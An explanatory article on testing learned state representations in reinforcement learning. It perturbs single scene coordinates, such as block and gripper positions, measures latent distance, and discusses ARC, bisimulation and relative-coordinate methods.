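# Testing what a learned state representation depends on by perturbing observation coordinates

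## State representations and the question the test asks

State representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can turn what it observes into a compact vector of numbers. The agent chooses its actions using this vector, called its state representation, instead of the raw camera image or sensor readings. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as keeping what matters for the task and filtering out the rest. For example, a self-driving car needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but has little use for the colour of the buildings. What information the vector keeps depends on how the encoder that produces it was trained, and the numbers in the vector aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers therefore test the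 representation by changing one quantity in the scene, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much the vector changes.

### The scene, the encoder and latent distance

A robot arm is above a table with one block on it. Six numbers describe this scene: the gripper's position over the table (gx, gy), its height (gz), the block's position (bx, by) and the block's angle (bθ). They form the state s = (gx, gy, gz, bx, by, bθ). Each is a coordinate, a quantity that an experimenter can adjust separately from the rest.

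The agent's observation is what it receives. In a simulator this may be the six numbers themselves. A real robot more often has a camera, and the six numbers then help determine the picture but do not appear in it. The picture also depends on coordinates that the list leaves out, such as the lighting and the colour of the table. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) models observations as the product of separate factors, such as background, object position and type of robot arm, and calls a factor task-relevant if it causally influences the correct action. For an arm that has to push the block to a mark, the block's position is task-relevant and the colour of the table is not.

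The encoder φ is the learned function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a representation vector. φ(s) is the vector for scene s, or for a picture of s if the agent has a camera. The vectors it produces make up the latent space. A representation can be longer than the list of coordinates. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) used vectors of 192 numbers for a version of the video game Pong whose true state has six, not counting velocities. A single entry also need not correspond to a single coordinate. Information about the block's position may be spread over dozens of entries and mixed with other information, so reading a vector entry by entry is seldom informative.

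Distances avoid this problem. The latent distance between scenes s and s′ is the length of the difference between their vectors, ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖. Most of the work discussed here uses Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. Echchahed and Castro list alternatives, including the sum of absolute differences and measures that use only the angle between the two vectors.

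### What a representation is for

The simplest use of a state representation φ(s) is as input to a policy, the function that picks the agent's next action. A policy has less information to process when its input is φ(s) rather than every pixel, and it usually learns faster if the encoder has kept the information needed to choose actions.

Latent distance can also be part of the reward. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but in many tasks the reward arrives only on success, so an untrained agent has nothing to learn from. In *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018) use reward shaping, adding a term that increases as the agent gets closer to the goal state g in latent space: r(s) = r_sparse(s, g) − ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.

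A third group of agents uses the distance directly to plan. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the agent encodes an image of the desired outcome as a goal vector and predicts the latent vector that each candidate sequence of actions would lead to. It searches for the sequence whose predicted final vector has the smallest squared distance to the goal vector, carries out the first few actions, and then plans again.

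When an arm acts to minimise a distance, the relative weight of the coordinates strongly affects what it does. Suppose the latent distance on the table grows mainly with the position of the gripper. An arm that minimises it will move the gripper to its position in the goal picture but may leave the block behind. Using the six raw numbers instead of a learned vector does not solve the problem, because their weights depend on the units. Turning the block by one radian counts as much as carrying it one metre. Ghosh and colleagues point to the same difficulty in a walking robot, whose joint angles in radians weigh as much as its position in metres.

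In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. These policies succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. When the researchers moved the target object, the arm kept reaching for where the object had stood in the training demonstrations. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5, a stronger policy, still succeeded sometimes at shifts of up to roughly 0.4. In *RoboHarness* (2026), π0.5 averaged 2.33% success on LIBERO-PRO's position shifts, and 57.2% with an added system that draws on memories of earlier successes and failures.

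The opposite fault is to depend on something that should not matter. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations that always paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with a second instruction. When the robot received the second instruction but the camera was at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

Neither experiment shows whether the fault lies in the encoder or the policy. The encoder may have mapped the old and new block positions to nearly the same vector, in which case no policy reading that vector could do much better. Or the two vectors may have differed clearly without the policy using the difference. These faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires examining the representation itself.

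### How encoders learn

Later sections compare encoders from four kinds of training.

Reconstruction trains the encoder together with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the observation from the vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also pushes the vectors towards a chosen distribution, typically a Gaussian. Echchahed and Castro warn that reconstruction can preserve useless detail when the task-relevant part takes up little of the observation, such as a small block in a picture of a large table.

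Inverse dynamics trains a network to predict the action that led from one state to the next, given only the two representation vectors. The representation therefore tends to encode whatever the agent's own actions change. A variant in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) predicts a whole sequence of actions from the first and last vectors.

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the current state s and a goal g and outputs actions a that lead towards the goal. It can learn from a fixed set of recordings. The usual method, described in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), relabels states in the recordings as goals. Ghosh and colleagues derive an encoder from such a policy by placing two goals far apart when reaching them calls for different actions. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) instead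 describes a goal by how many time steps away it is from every other state.

World models learn to predict what follows from an action. LeWorldModel (LeWM) predicts the next latent vector and is not trained to reconstruct the image. If it were trained on prediction alone, the encoder could succeed by giving every image the same vector, so Maes and colleagues add a loss term that spreads the vectors into a Gaussian distribution.

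How an encoder is trained can determine which coordinates its representation keeps. Karmann and colleagues trained one encoder architecture on Pong in several ways, then checked which parts of the game a separate network could recover from the encoder's vectors. When the encoder was trained with inverse dynamics, the network recovered the two bats, which the actions control, but not the ball or the score. With LeWM at its default setting, it recovered the score but not the ball or the bats. After a search over LeWM's settings, it could recover the bats and most of the information about the ball. Measuring an encoder directly is therefore more reliable than inferring what it keeps from the kind of training used.

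### The test in one line

Pick a coordinate j and an amount δ. Encode the scene, change coordinate j by δ, encode again, and take the distance:

latent shift = ‖φ(s + δeⱼ) − φ(s)‖

The vector eⱼ has a 1 in place j and 0 everywhere else, so s + δeⱼ is the same scene with one coordinate changed. If the observations are camera images, the experimenter redraws or rearranges the scene and encodes the new image. In the table example, the experimenter moves the block 5 cm to the right while keeping the gripper still, records the latent shift, puts the block back, and then repeats the measurement by moving the gripper 5 cm. If moving the block shifts the latent much more, the representation is more sensitive to the block's position than to the gripper's, for changes of that size around that scene. Ghosh and colleagues used an early form of the test on a simulated arm pushing a block.

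Sometimes the desired result is a shift near zero rather than a large one. For example, *The Right Future for Action* (2026) changes the background texture or lighting while keeping the simulated scene the same, then compares the resulting shift with the average distance between different scenes.

### Containing, sensitivity and reliance

People use the phrase "the representation depends on the block" for three different claims. An invented encoder, simple enough to check by hand, keeps them apart. Let it produce three numbers from the six, with lengths in metres:

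φ(s) = (10·bx, 10·by, 0.1·gx)

A representation contains a coordinate if a separately trained model, called a probe, can recover the coordinate from the vector. Decodability is how accurately the probe recovers it. This encoder's representation contains gx, since multiplying the third number by ten returns gx exactly. Recovery is less exact in real cases. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), probes recovered gripper and object positions on one manipulation task to within about 3 cm.

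Sensitivity is how far the latent vector shifts when a coordinate changes by a specified amount. Suppose moving the block 10 cm along x shifts the vector by 1, and moving the gripper 10 cm along x shifts it by 0.01. The encoder preserves both coordinates perfectly but is a hundred times more sensitive to the block's. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, find the same difference in trained world models, where a probe can recover the state accurately even though the state barely influences latent distance. For planning, sensitivity is what matters, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, accordingly call the usual question of what a latent vector encodes incomplete.

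An encoder can also be sensitive to a coordinate that a probe cannot recover. If its only output is bx − gx, moving either object changes that output, but a probe cannot recover either position from it when the two vary independently. A probe can also recover a coordinate to which the encoder is not sensitive. The invented encoder leaves out gy, but if the gripper holds the block in every recorded scene, then gy equals by and a probe can recover it from the second number, even though changing gy alone would not change the encoder's output. Karmann and colleagues randomised starting states and actions in their games to reduce this risk.

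An agent relies on a coordinate if changing that coordinate changes what the agent does. The invented encoder has three outputs, z1, z2 and z3. Suppose a policy moves the gripper along x at speed 0.1·z1 − 10·z3. This equals bx − gx, so the gripper heads for the block. The policy relies equally on both positions, even though the encoder is a hundred times more sensitive to the block's, because the policy's weights undo the encoder's scaling. A second policy, with speed 0.4 − 10·z3, moves the gripper to the fixed point 0.4 wherever the block is, much as the arms did in LIBERO-PRO. This agent does not rely on the block's position at all, although the representation is unchanged and still most sensitive to it. A planner that minimises latent distance has no such weights to adjust, so sensitivity is a closer, though still imperfect, guide to what it relies on.

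Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found this kind of gap in four current robot policies. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different visible, reachable object. In simulation, the robots went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet probes could recover the new target from the policies' internal vectors with high accuracy, and the policies' intermediate action predictions shifted with the instruction. Because the experiment changed words, not positions, it does not show how often the same gap occurs for coordinates. It does show that a successful probe and a measurable response are not enough to infer that the encoded information controls the robot's behavior.

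The distinction between information that can be decoded and information that is used predates robot learning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience: experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. To establish use, they advise removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Perturbing an observation coordinate and measuring only the encoder's output does only part of this, because it doesn't show whether the action changes.

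### Where the test sits among other evaluations

According to Echchahed and Castro, the most common way to judge a representation is to let an agent learn a task with it and record the total reward. This measures what designers ultimately care about, but it is slow, needs many repetitions because results vary from run to run, and depends on the learning algorithm as well as the encoder. A poor score also does not identify which coordinate was missing or underweighted.

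Statistics of the latent vectors are much easier to compute. They include how much each entry varies, how strongly the entries correlate, and how many independent directions the vectors effectively span. They reveal when an encoder gives every scene almost the same vector, but they involve no coordinates, so an encoder that tracked only the table's lighting could score well.

Probes identify specific coordinates, but this requires the true coordinate values for a large set of scenes. Another check finds each scene's nearest neighbours in latent space and measures how far apart their true states are, which also requires those values.

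The survey describes two perturbation methods. One alters small random parts of an observation and counts how many entries of the vector change, to measure whether the encoder keeps separate factors in separate entries. The other disturbs regions of the image and records the change in the policy's output, which gives evidence of what the policy relies on. The coordinate test instead alters a named physical quantity and measures how far the whole vector moves. It needs no probe or new training run, but it requires enough control over the scene to move the block without changing the gripper, camera or light.

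## A complete example: robot and object coordinates in actionable representations

In 2018 Ghosh and colleagues ran the test on three simulated robots: a wheeled car, a four-legged walker and an arm that pushes a block. Their study covers every step, from naming the coordinates to comparing the result with what an agent later learns. Its appendices describe the training in enough detail for a reader to look for other explanations of the result. They tested an encoder that produces an actionable representation for control (ARC), which they designed to keep only what matters for choosing actions.

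### From actions to distances

The paper illustrates the idea with three houses, A, B and C. A and B are close together, but a car reaches them by completely different roads, while B and C are along the same route. ARC should therefore place B far from A and close to C.

The method starts from a goal-conditioned policy that the researchers have already trained. In state s, the policy gives a probability distribution over actions, π(a | s, s₁), for reaching goal s₁, and another for reaching goal s₂. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two such distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The actionable distance between the two goals adds the divergences in both directions and averages over the states s from which the agent might set out:

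D_Act(s₁, s₂) = E_s[ KL(π(a | s, s₁) ‖ π(a | s, s₂)) + KL(π(a | s, s₂) ‖ π(a | s, s₁)) ]

The average is needed because two goals can call for the same action from one place and opposite actions from another. To fit the encoder φ, Ghosh and colleagues make latent distances match actionable distances as closely as possible:

minimise over φ: E[ (‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ − D_Act(s₁, s₂))² ]

They ran the trained policy 500 times for 100 steps each, with arbitrary starts and goals, and took all the states in both formulas from those runs. The objective does not require the encoder to reproduce the state.

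In the earlier example of the arm, the table and the block, two goals might have the same gripper position but block positions 20 cm apart. The arm has to push the block in different directions, so from almost any starting state the policy takes different actions for the two goals. If two goals instead have the same block position but gripper positions 20 cm apart, the arm does much the same thing until the block is in position, and its actions differ only at the end. The average divergence is smaller in this case, so ARC should be less sensitive to the gripper's position than to the block's.

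This reasoning treats states as goals to reach. Every action depends on the gripper's current position, but that position enters the formula through s, and the average over s removes it. An encoder fitted this way can therefore be insensitive to the gripper's position.

The appendix adds a detail that makes the distance easier to interpret. The policy's action distribution is a Gaussian with a mean μ(s, g), which a network computes, and a learned covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is the same for all states and goals, as the description suggests, the actionable distance reduces to

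D_Act(s₁, s₂) = E_s[ Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ ], where Δ = μ(s, s₁) − μ(s, s₂)

The paper does not give this form, but it follows from the standard formula for the divergence between two Gaussians. Actionable distance grows with the square of the difference between mean actions. A coordinate that changes the mean action twice as much as another therefore adds four times as much to the distance, which would tend to widen the gap between important and secondary coordinates. The paper is slightly inconsistent because its appendix computes the divergence in only one direction, but with a constant Σ this halves every distance and leaves all comparisons unchanged.

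Distances in a Euclidean latent space also can't always match squared differences. For example, suppose three goals call for mean actions of 0, 1 and 2 along a single axis, with variance 1. Their actionable distances are 1, 1 and 4, but the longest side of a triangle can't exceed the sum of the other two, which is 2. The encoder can only approximate these distances, and the formula alone doesn't determine how, which is a good reason to perturb the encoder's input and measure the effect.

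### The perturbations and what they showed

For each robot, Ghosh and colleagues named one factor that they considered important for decisions and one that they considered secondary.

| Robot | State | Important factor | Secondary factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled car | Position, heading and speeds | Position | Heading |
| Four-legged "ant" | Position, body orientation and joint angles | Position of the centre of mass | Joint angles |
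| Sawyer arm with a block | Positions of the end-effector (the arm's hand) and the block | Block position | End-effector position |

They varied each factor and compared three representations of the perturbed states: ARC, a VAE trained on the same recordings, and the raw state. They expected a good representation to vary widely with the important factor and little with the secondary one.

To display the results they used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which draws high-dimensional points on a flat page. As Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the method takes a table of distances δᵢⱼ between pairs of points and looks for a layout whose own distances dᵢⱼ match them. In its metric form it minimises a quantity called stress:

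stress = Σ wᵢⱼ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)²

The weights wᵢⱼ set how much each pair counts. A computer usually minimises stress through repeated small improvements, which may stop short of the best layout. Often no perfect layout exists. For example, four points that are all 1 apart form a tetrahedron, and no flat drawing keeps all six distances equal. With equal weights, stress also penalises an error of 0.1 equally whether the true distance is 0.2 or 20, so a layout can preserve large distances while badly distorting a tight cluster. Such a plot can show that one cloud of points is much wider than another, but it is unreliable for estimating how much wider. The latent shifts could have been compared without a plot, since each is a single number however long the vector is.

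In the ARC plots, perturbing the important factor spread the points widely, and perturbing the secondary factor left them close together. The plots for the VAE and the raw state showed the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that ARC captures the ant's centre of mass, the car's position and the block's position, and suppresses joint angles, heading and arm movement.

A reward-shaping experiment supports this for the ant. The researchers trained the policy and ARC in a square 2 m across, then had the ant learn to reach goals in a square 8 m across. When ARC distances shaped its reward, the ant learned faster and performed better in the end than with any other learned representation they tried. It did about as well as with a hand-made shaping term based on the distance between centres of mass. If joint angles had made up much of the latent distance, the ant would have earned reward for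 copying the goal's leg posture and would probably have done worse than with the hand-made term.

In another experiment, the ant had to reach a target while avoiding a circular danger zone, and its policy received only φ(s) as input. With ARC, the policy had a high success rate by iteration 100, when a policy using the next best representation reached the goal only 5% of the time. Changing the joint angles moves φ(s) very little, but ARC probably still contains them, because a walking policy needs some information about where the legs are. Ghosh and colleagues did not train a probe to check this.

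### How the training could have produced the pattern

The paper gives neither the sizes of the perturbations nor the ratios between the resulting shifts. This is a serious gap because an encoder that is equally sensitive to two coordinates will still produce a wide cloud for one and a narrow cloud for the other if the experimenter moves the first much further.

The raw-state plots partly fill this gap. For the raw state, the shift is the size of the perturbation in the state's own units. Both of the arm's factors are positions, so they share a unit. If the reported pattern holds for the arm's raw-state plot, the researchers must have moved the end-effector further than the block. Suppose they moved the end-effector 20 cm and the block 10 cm, and ARC shifted by 1 and 5. Per centimetre, ARC would be ten times as sensitive to the block as to the end-effector, rather than the five times that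 the shifts suggest. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the correction follows from the reported pattern.

This reading doesn't apply to the ant or the car, whose raw states mix metres with radians. Measuring position in centimetres would multiply its spread by a hundred and could reverse what the plot shows. The section on measuring the shift covers units in general. The raw shift also depends on how many coordinates change. Turning all eight of the ant's joints by 0.1 radians gives a raw shift of 0.28, while moving the ant 0.1 m along both x and y gives 0.14.

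The VAE's training minimises squared error on these same raw numbers, so it is not an independent second comparison. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) gives the velocities of an ant's joints as an example of the variable but unimportant detail that a VAE has to reconstruct. Ghosh and colleagues also trained encoders on inverse dynamics and on prediction for their other experiments, but left them out of the perturbation plots, so those plots can't show whether the pattern is special to ARC or common among encoders that learn from actions.

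The policy's reward may explain more of the result than any of this. The explanations that follow are inferences from the training details, and the paper reports no experiments that test them.

The ant's policy received no reward until every position coordinate was within 1 m of the goal and every joint within 1 radian. The reward was then 1 minus the largest remaining error. If an ant is 0.6 m from the goal along x and 0.3 radians off in one joint, with smaller errors elsewhere, its reward is 0.4. Eliminating the joint error leaves the reward at 0.4, while halving the x error raises it to 0.7. A margin of 1 radian, about 57 degrees, is also so wide that an ant in an ordinary stance may already satisfy it for most joints. A policy trained on this reward will probably act much the same for two goals that differ only in leg posture. The actionable distance between those goals will then be small,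 and ARC will reproduce it.

Training the arm on the success reward alone took too many samples, so the researchers subtracted two penalties from that reward. One is the distance between the hand and the block's current position, and the other is twice the distance between the block and its goal position. The hand's goal position affects only the success reward, which allows a tolerance of 0.3. The arm's policy could therefore learn to ignore most of what a goal specifies about the hand, and an encoder built from the policy's actions would then be insensitive to the hand almost by construction.

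This objection applies less to the car. Its tolerance was 0.5, or about 29 degrees of heading, and the car's heading can easily be off by more than that, so its policy had to depend on the goal's heading. ARC may respond less to heading because the car can turn on the spot by driving its two wheels at different speeds, so the final heading need only affect its last few actions.

The choice of latent size may also have influenced the result. The researchers tried vectors of 2, 3 and 4 numbers for the car and 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 for the ant, and kept whichever did best on the reward-shaping task. Because that task rewards reaching positions, the selection would favour encoders whose distances follow position, and a shorter vector may also have less room for joint angles. The selection also makes the match with hand-made shaping less independent of the perturbation plots than it first appears.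 But the researchers tuned the VAE's latent size and the weight of one of its loss terms on the same task, and its representation was still not most sensitive to position, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two encoders.

Ghosh and colleagues tested one pair of factors per robot and decided which of the two was important, leaving out, for example, the ant's body orientation and the car's speed. Their choices are plausible, but such judgements can be wrong. *CALIPER* (2026) audited a benchmark by simulating pairs of scenes that differed in a single physical property, with no learned model involved. In 13 of 20 combinations of task and property, the change had no effect on the recorded outcome. For instance, mass and friction made no difference where the robot released an object above a surface and it fell.

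Even so, the study supports the claim that an encoder fitted to a policy's actions gave relatively more weight to position than one trained to reconstruct the state, at least for these robots and rewards. Ghosh and colleagues appear to have put the same perturbed states through all three representations, so perturbation sizes alone can't explain why ARC reversed the order that the other two gave. The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that ARC identifies which parts of a state matter for control. ARC learned which parts of a goal affected its policy, and for the ant and the arm, the researchers had largely determined those parts when they wrote the reward.

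### Related tests on other encoders

Nachum and colleagues, including Levine, had published a very similar test a month earlier. A simulated ant had to push a small block through a U-shaped corridor, and the encoder compressed each observation into two numbers. They recorded a successful run and, at four moments in it, perturbed either the ant's x and y coordinates or the block's. This design avoids two of the problems above, because both factors are positions in the same units and a two-number representation needs no projection. They also left the answer open, noting that either the ant's position or the block's would make a suitable representation. The representation depended mostly on the block's position, except near the start of the run, where they found "a healthy mix of the two".

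That exception shows that measuring at a single point can mislead, since the same encoder can favour different coordinates in different scenes. Nachum and colleagues find the emphasis on the block sensible because the task's reward depends mainly on where the block is. However, their encoder's training objective contains no reward. It trains the encoder to make future representations predictable from the current state and the next few actions. The task's reward could affect the encoder only through the experience the agent collected while learning to push the block. Like the ARC study, the paper gives neither perturbation sizes nor numerical shifts.

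Position can also dominate a representation learned without a goal-conditioned policy. In *Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2019), an encoder received an ant's position and full joint data as the ant moved about a maze. Its vectors clustered mainly by position, and reward shaping with them again performed about as well as a hand-made reward. Position and posture vary together in these states, so the clusters are weaker evidence about sensitivity than a perturbation would be. They still suggest that the ARC result for the ant is not specific to actionable distance.

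In *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to produce a picture they call a perturbation map. An agent stands at the centre of a grid 15 squares wide. They add a single obstacle at one location, record how far the representation moves, and repeat this for every location around the agent. Brighter squares mark larger shifts. Every perturbation is the same object in a different place, so the shifts can be compared without reconciling units.

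One encoder learned by inverse dynamics over a single step, and its sensitivity map was bright only for obstacles directly beside the agent. A second encoder, called action-bisimulation, places two states far apart if their single-step representations differ or if the states that follow them differ. Its map extended to more distant obstacles. In a corridor that the agent could not leave, changing obstacles outside the walls hardly changed the representation, although the agent could see them. In a maze, the sensitive region almost exactly matched the squares that the agent could reach.

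Here the layout of the walls determines which obstacles matter, so the test relies less on the experimenter's judgement than it did for the ant's joints. Rudolph and colleagues also repeated the training and measurement with different values of a parameter c, which sets how much weight later states receive. The sensitive region grew as they raised c from 0.25 to 0.99, though training could become unstable at very high values. One could check ARC similarly by retraining the ant's policy with a much tighter tolerance on joint angles. If the reward explains the 2018 result, ARC's sensitivity to the joints should rise.

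More recent studies report numbers. *CausalDreamer* (2026) tests a world model that uses separate groups of latent variables for content that affects the reward and content that does not. The experiment replays the same simulator states and actions with a different background and measures where the representation changes. On two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the groups meant for irrelevant content, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of a representation without that separation. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) is closest to the original comparison of an agent with the block it pushes. It moves each by one pixel in 4,000 scenes and reports the average change in the representation for each.

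## Choosing coordinates and stating the expected result

Suppose that moving the block by one pixel shifts a representation five times as far as moving the agent by one pixel. This is probably what the designer wants if the agent has to push the block onto a mark, but it is a fault if the agent has to reach the mark itself and the block is just lying in a corner. The experimenter therefore needs a stated expectation to judge a sensitivity against, and should write it down before measuring, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any ratio afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues chose their important factors by judgement, but experimenters can often derive the expectation from the task, the encoder's training objective or the rules of the environment.

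The training objective and the task can imply different expected results. An encoder can pass a test based on the objective, which shows that training worked as intended, and still fail a test based on the task, which checks whether the encoder is useful.

The task mainly determines which latent shifts should be zero. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) split the scene behind an observation into a task-relevant state s and noise ξ. The noise evolves on its own, whatever the agent does, and affects neither s nor the reward. An ideal encoder for the task ignores ξ, so perturbing any coordinate that belongs to ξ should produce zero latent shift.

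For the other coordinates, the task sets a weaker requirement. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation sufficient if it gives two states the same vector only when the best policy acts identically in both. A stricter version requires every action to have the same Q-value (expected total future reward) in both states. This guarantees that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, can find the best policy from the representation. A self-driving car's encoder must therefore respond when a traffic light changes from red to green. Sufficiency doesn't determine how large the response should be, which matters if a planner will use the distances between vectors.

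### What each training objective should keep

Bisimulation does supply sizes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. The bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − c)·|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c·W₁(p(·|s, a), p(·|s′, a)) ]

R is the reward, p is the distribution of next states, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W₁ is the distance between the two next states.

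For example, suppose two scenes differ only in whether a single reward of 1 will arrive n steps from now, whatever the agent does. Their distance is (1 − c)·cⁿ. With c = 0.9, this is 0.1 for an immediate reward and about 0.035 for a reward ten steps away. An encoder that reproduces the metric should produce latent shifts in the same proportion.

Reconstruction differs because its training error is summed over pixels, so a small object contributes little to it. In an image 64 pixels square, moving an agent that is two pixels square changes at most 8 of 4,096 pixels. An encoder can therefore leave the agent out and still rebuild the image almost perfectly. Rudolph and colleagues give this explanation for the poor results of a reconstruction-trained encoder in their navigation tasks.

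Rakelly and colleagues analysed three objectives for learning from sequences of states. The first makes the current representation and action as informative as possible about the next representation. They proved that this objective is sufficient for any reward, but its encoder has to retain all predictable information, including a predictable background. It may discard noise that is redrawn at every step. The second objective leaves out the action, so its encoder may lose anything that the latest action completely determines. The third is inverse dynamics, which may lose anything outside the agent's control.

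The researchers tested the predictions on a simple game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on its output. With the inverse-dynamics encoder, agents learned more slowly and reached lower final scores, and a decoder located the fruit poorly. In a second version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A decoder reading the output of the encoder trained without actions did only about as well as chance at telling whether the gripper was open.

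Training the inverse-dynamics encoder to predict the immediate reward as well does not guarantee that it will encode the fruit's position. While the fruit is falling, the immediate reward is the same wherever the fruit is, so the encoder can predict it without that information.

The table applies these rules to the game, with two kinds of background added.

| Coordinate | Reconstruction | Prediction from state and action | Inverse dynamics | Exact bisimulation |
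|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | Keep if it covers enough pixels | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Fruit position | Keep if it covers enough pixels | Keep | May drop | Keep |
| Frame of a looping background video | Keep | Keep | May drop | Zero shift |
| Fresh noise at every step | Keep as much as fits | May drop | May drop | Zero shift |

The prediction that the encoder "may drop" a coordinate is weak because the objective is equally satisfied whether the encoder keeps it or not, so either result is consistent with successful training. When Rakelly and colleagues put randomly coloured circles behind the game, the insufficient encoders fell further behind, possibly because they represented the circles instead of the fruit. To predict firmly that perturbing a coordinate will have no effect, an experimenter needs an objective that also penalises unnecessary information.

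### Relative positions and joint shifts

The choice of coordinates can hide what an encoder computes. Take again an encoder that outputs only the difference between two positions, k·(o − a), where o is the object's position along a line and a is the agent's. Moving either one alone by δ shifts the latent by k·|δ|. Moving both together by δ leaves it unchanged, so the encoder tracks neither position on its own. Someone who tested only one coordinate at a time would wrongly conclude that it tracks both equally.

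The next table compares three encoders, with k = 10 and moves of 10 cm.

| Encoder output | Move object | Move agent | Move both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10·(o − a) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (10·o, 10·a) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10·(o + a) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Single-coordinate tests can't separate these encoders, so the experimenter should also measure a joint shift, moving both things by the same amount in the same direction. If O, A and J are the shifts for the object, the agent and both together, then

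cos θ = (J² − O² − A²) / (2·O·A)

gives the angle between the directions in which the two moves push the representation. A value of −1 with O = A means that the moves cancel, as they do for a purely relative encoder. A value of 0 means that the encoder records them in separate directions. The formula is exact when the two effects add up, which for most neural networks is only approximately true and only for small moves.

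The expected shift in the encoder's output is zero only if the experimenter moves everything that the right action depends on. If an arm has to push a block onto a painted mark, moving the gripper and block together changes the block's distance from the mark, so the output should change. Moving the mark as well keeps that distance the same, but the arm's base stays in place. The output may still need to change, because the same push may need different joint movements close to the base than at full reach.

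In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) built relative coordinates into the agent's input, which is a list of objects instead of an image. Their method, ORCA, picks one object as the anchor, usually the one the player controls, and subtracts its position and velocity from those of every object. If the anchor has a heading, ORCA also rotates the scene to match it. The researchers proved that shifting or rotating the whole scene leaves this input unchanged. A common displacement b cancels in (pᵢ + b) − (p_anchor + b), and a common rotation also turns the anchor's heading, so rotating into the anchor's frame undoes it.

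Absolute coordinates contain the same relations, so a network could learn to do the subtraction itself, but the agents in this study had not learned it reliably. When the researchers added the same offset to every object's position in a set of Atari games, a transformer (a network that can relate any object in a list to any other) lost 50% of its score with absolute coordinates, and a simpler network lost 44%. With ORCA, the losses were about 1% and 5%. The offset did not change the ORCA agents' inputs, so their losses must be random variation between episodes, and differences of a few per cent are not meaningful in this test. Because the experiment measures scores, it is evidence about what the agents rely on more than about their internal representations.

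A relative frame helps only if its anchor matters to the task. In the game Tag, where the player chases a moving target among distractors, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor, compared with 1.8 for absolute coordinates. Yet shifting the whole scene has no effect on either the landmark version or the player version. A zero response to a joint shift can therefore show that an encoder doesn't depend on absolute position, but not that it has picked out the relation the agent needs.

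Relative inputs also distort comparisons between coordinates. Tag has nine objects: the player, the target, two landmarks and five distractors. With the player as anchor, moving the target by 1 unit changes one relative position, while moving the player by 1 unit changes all eight and shifts the input by a Euclidean distance of √8, or about 2.8. An encoder that passed these positions on unchanged would look nearly three times as sensitive to the player as to the target.

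ORCA discards the anchor's absolute position, but an agent can often recover it from objects that never move. Moving the player and target together while these landmarks stay put therefore changes the input. Derstroff and colleagues expect relative coordinates to have less of an advantage when position in the world is part of the task.

### Action-bisimulation and its perturbation maps

Action-bisimulation (Rudolph et al.) makes predictions detailed enough to compare with a full sensitivity map. The method replaces the reward in the bisimulation metric with control, so it needs only recordings of an agent acting at random and no task.

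Training begins with a one-step encoder ψ, which learns by inverse dynamics. A penalty on the size of its output discourages it from keeping anything that does not help to predict the action. The distance between two states is then

d(s, s′) = (1 − c)·‖ψ(s) − ψ(s′)‖₁ + c·Eₐ[ W₁(p(·|s, a), p(·|s′, a)) ]

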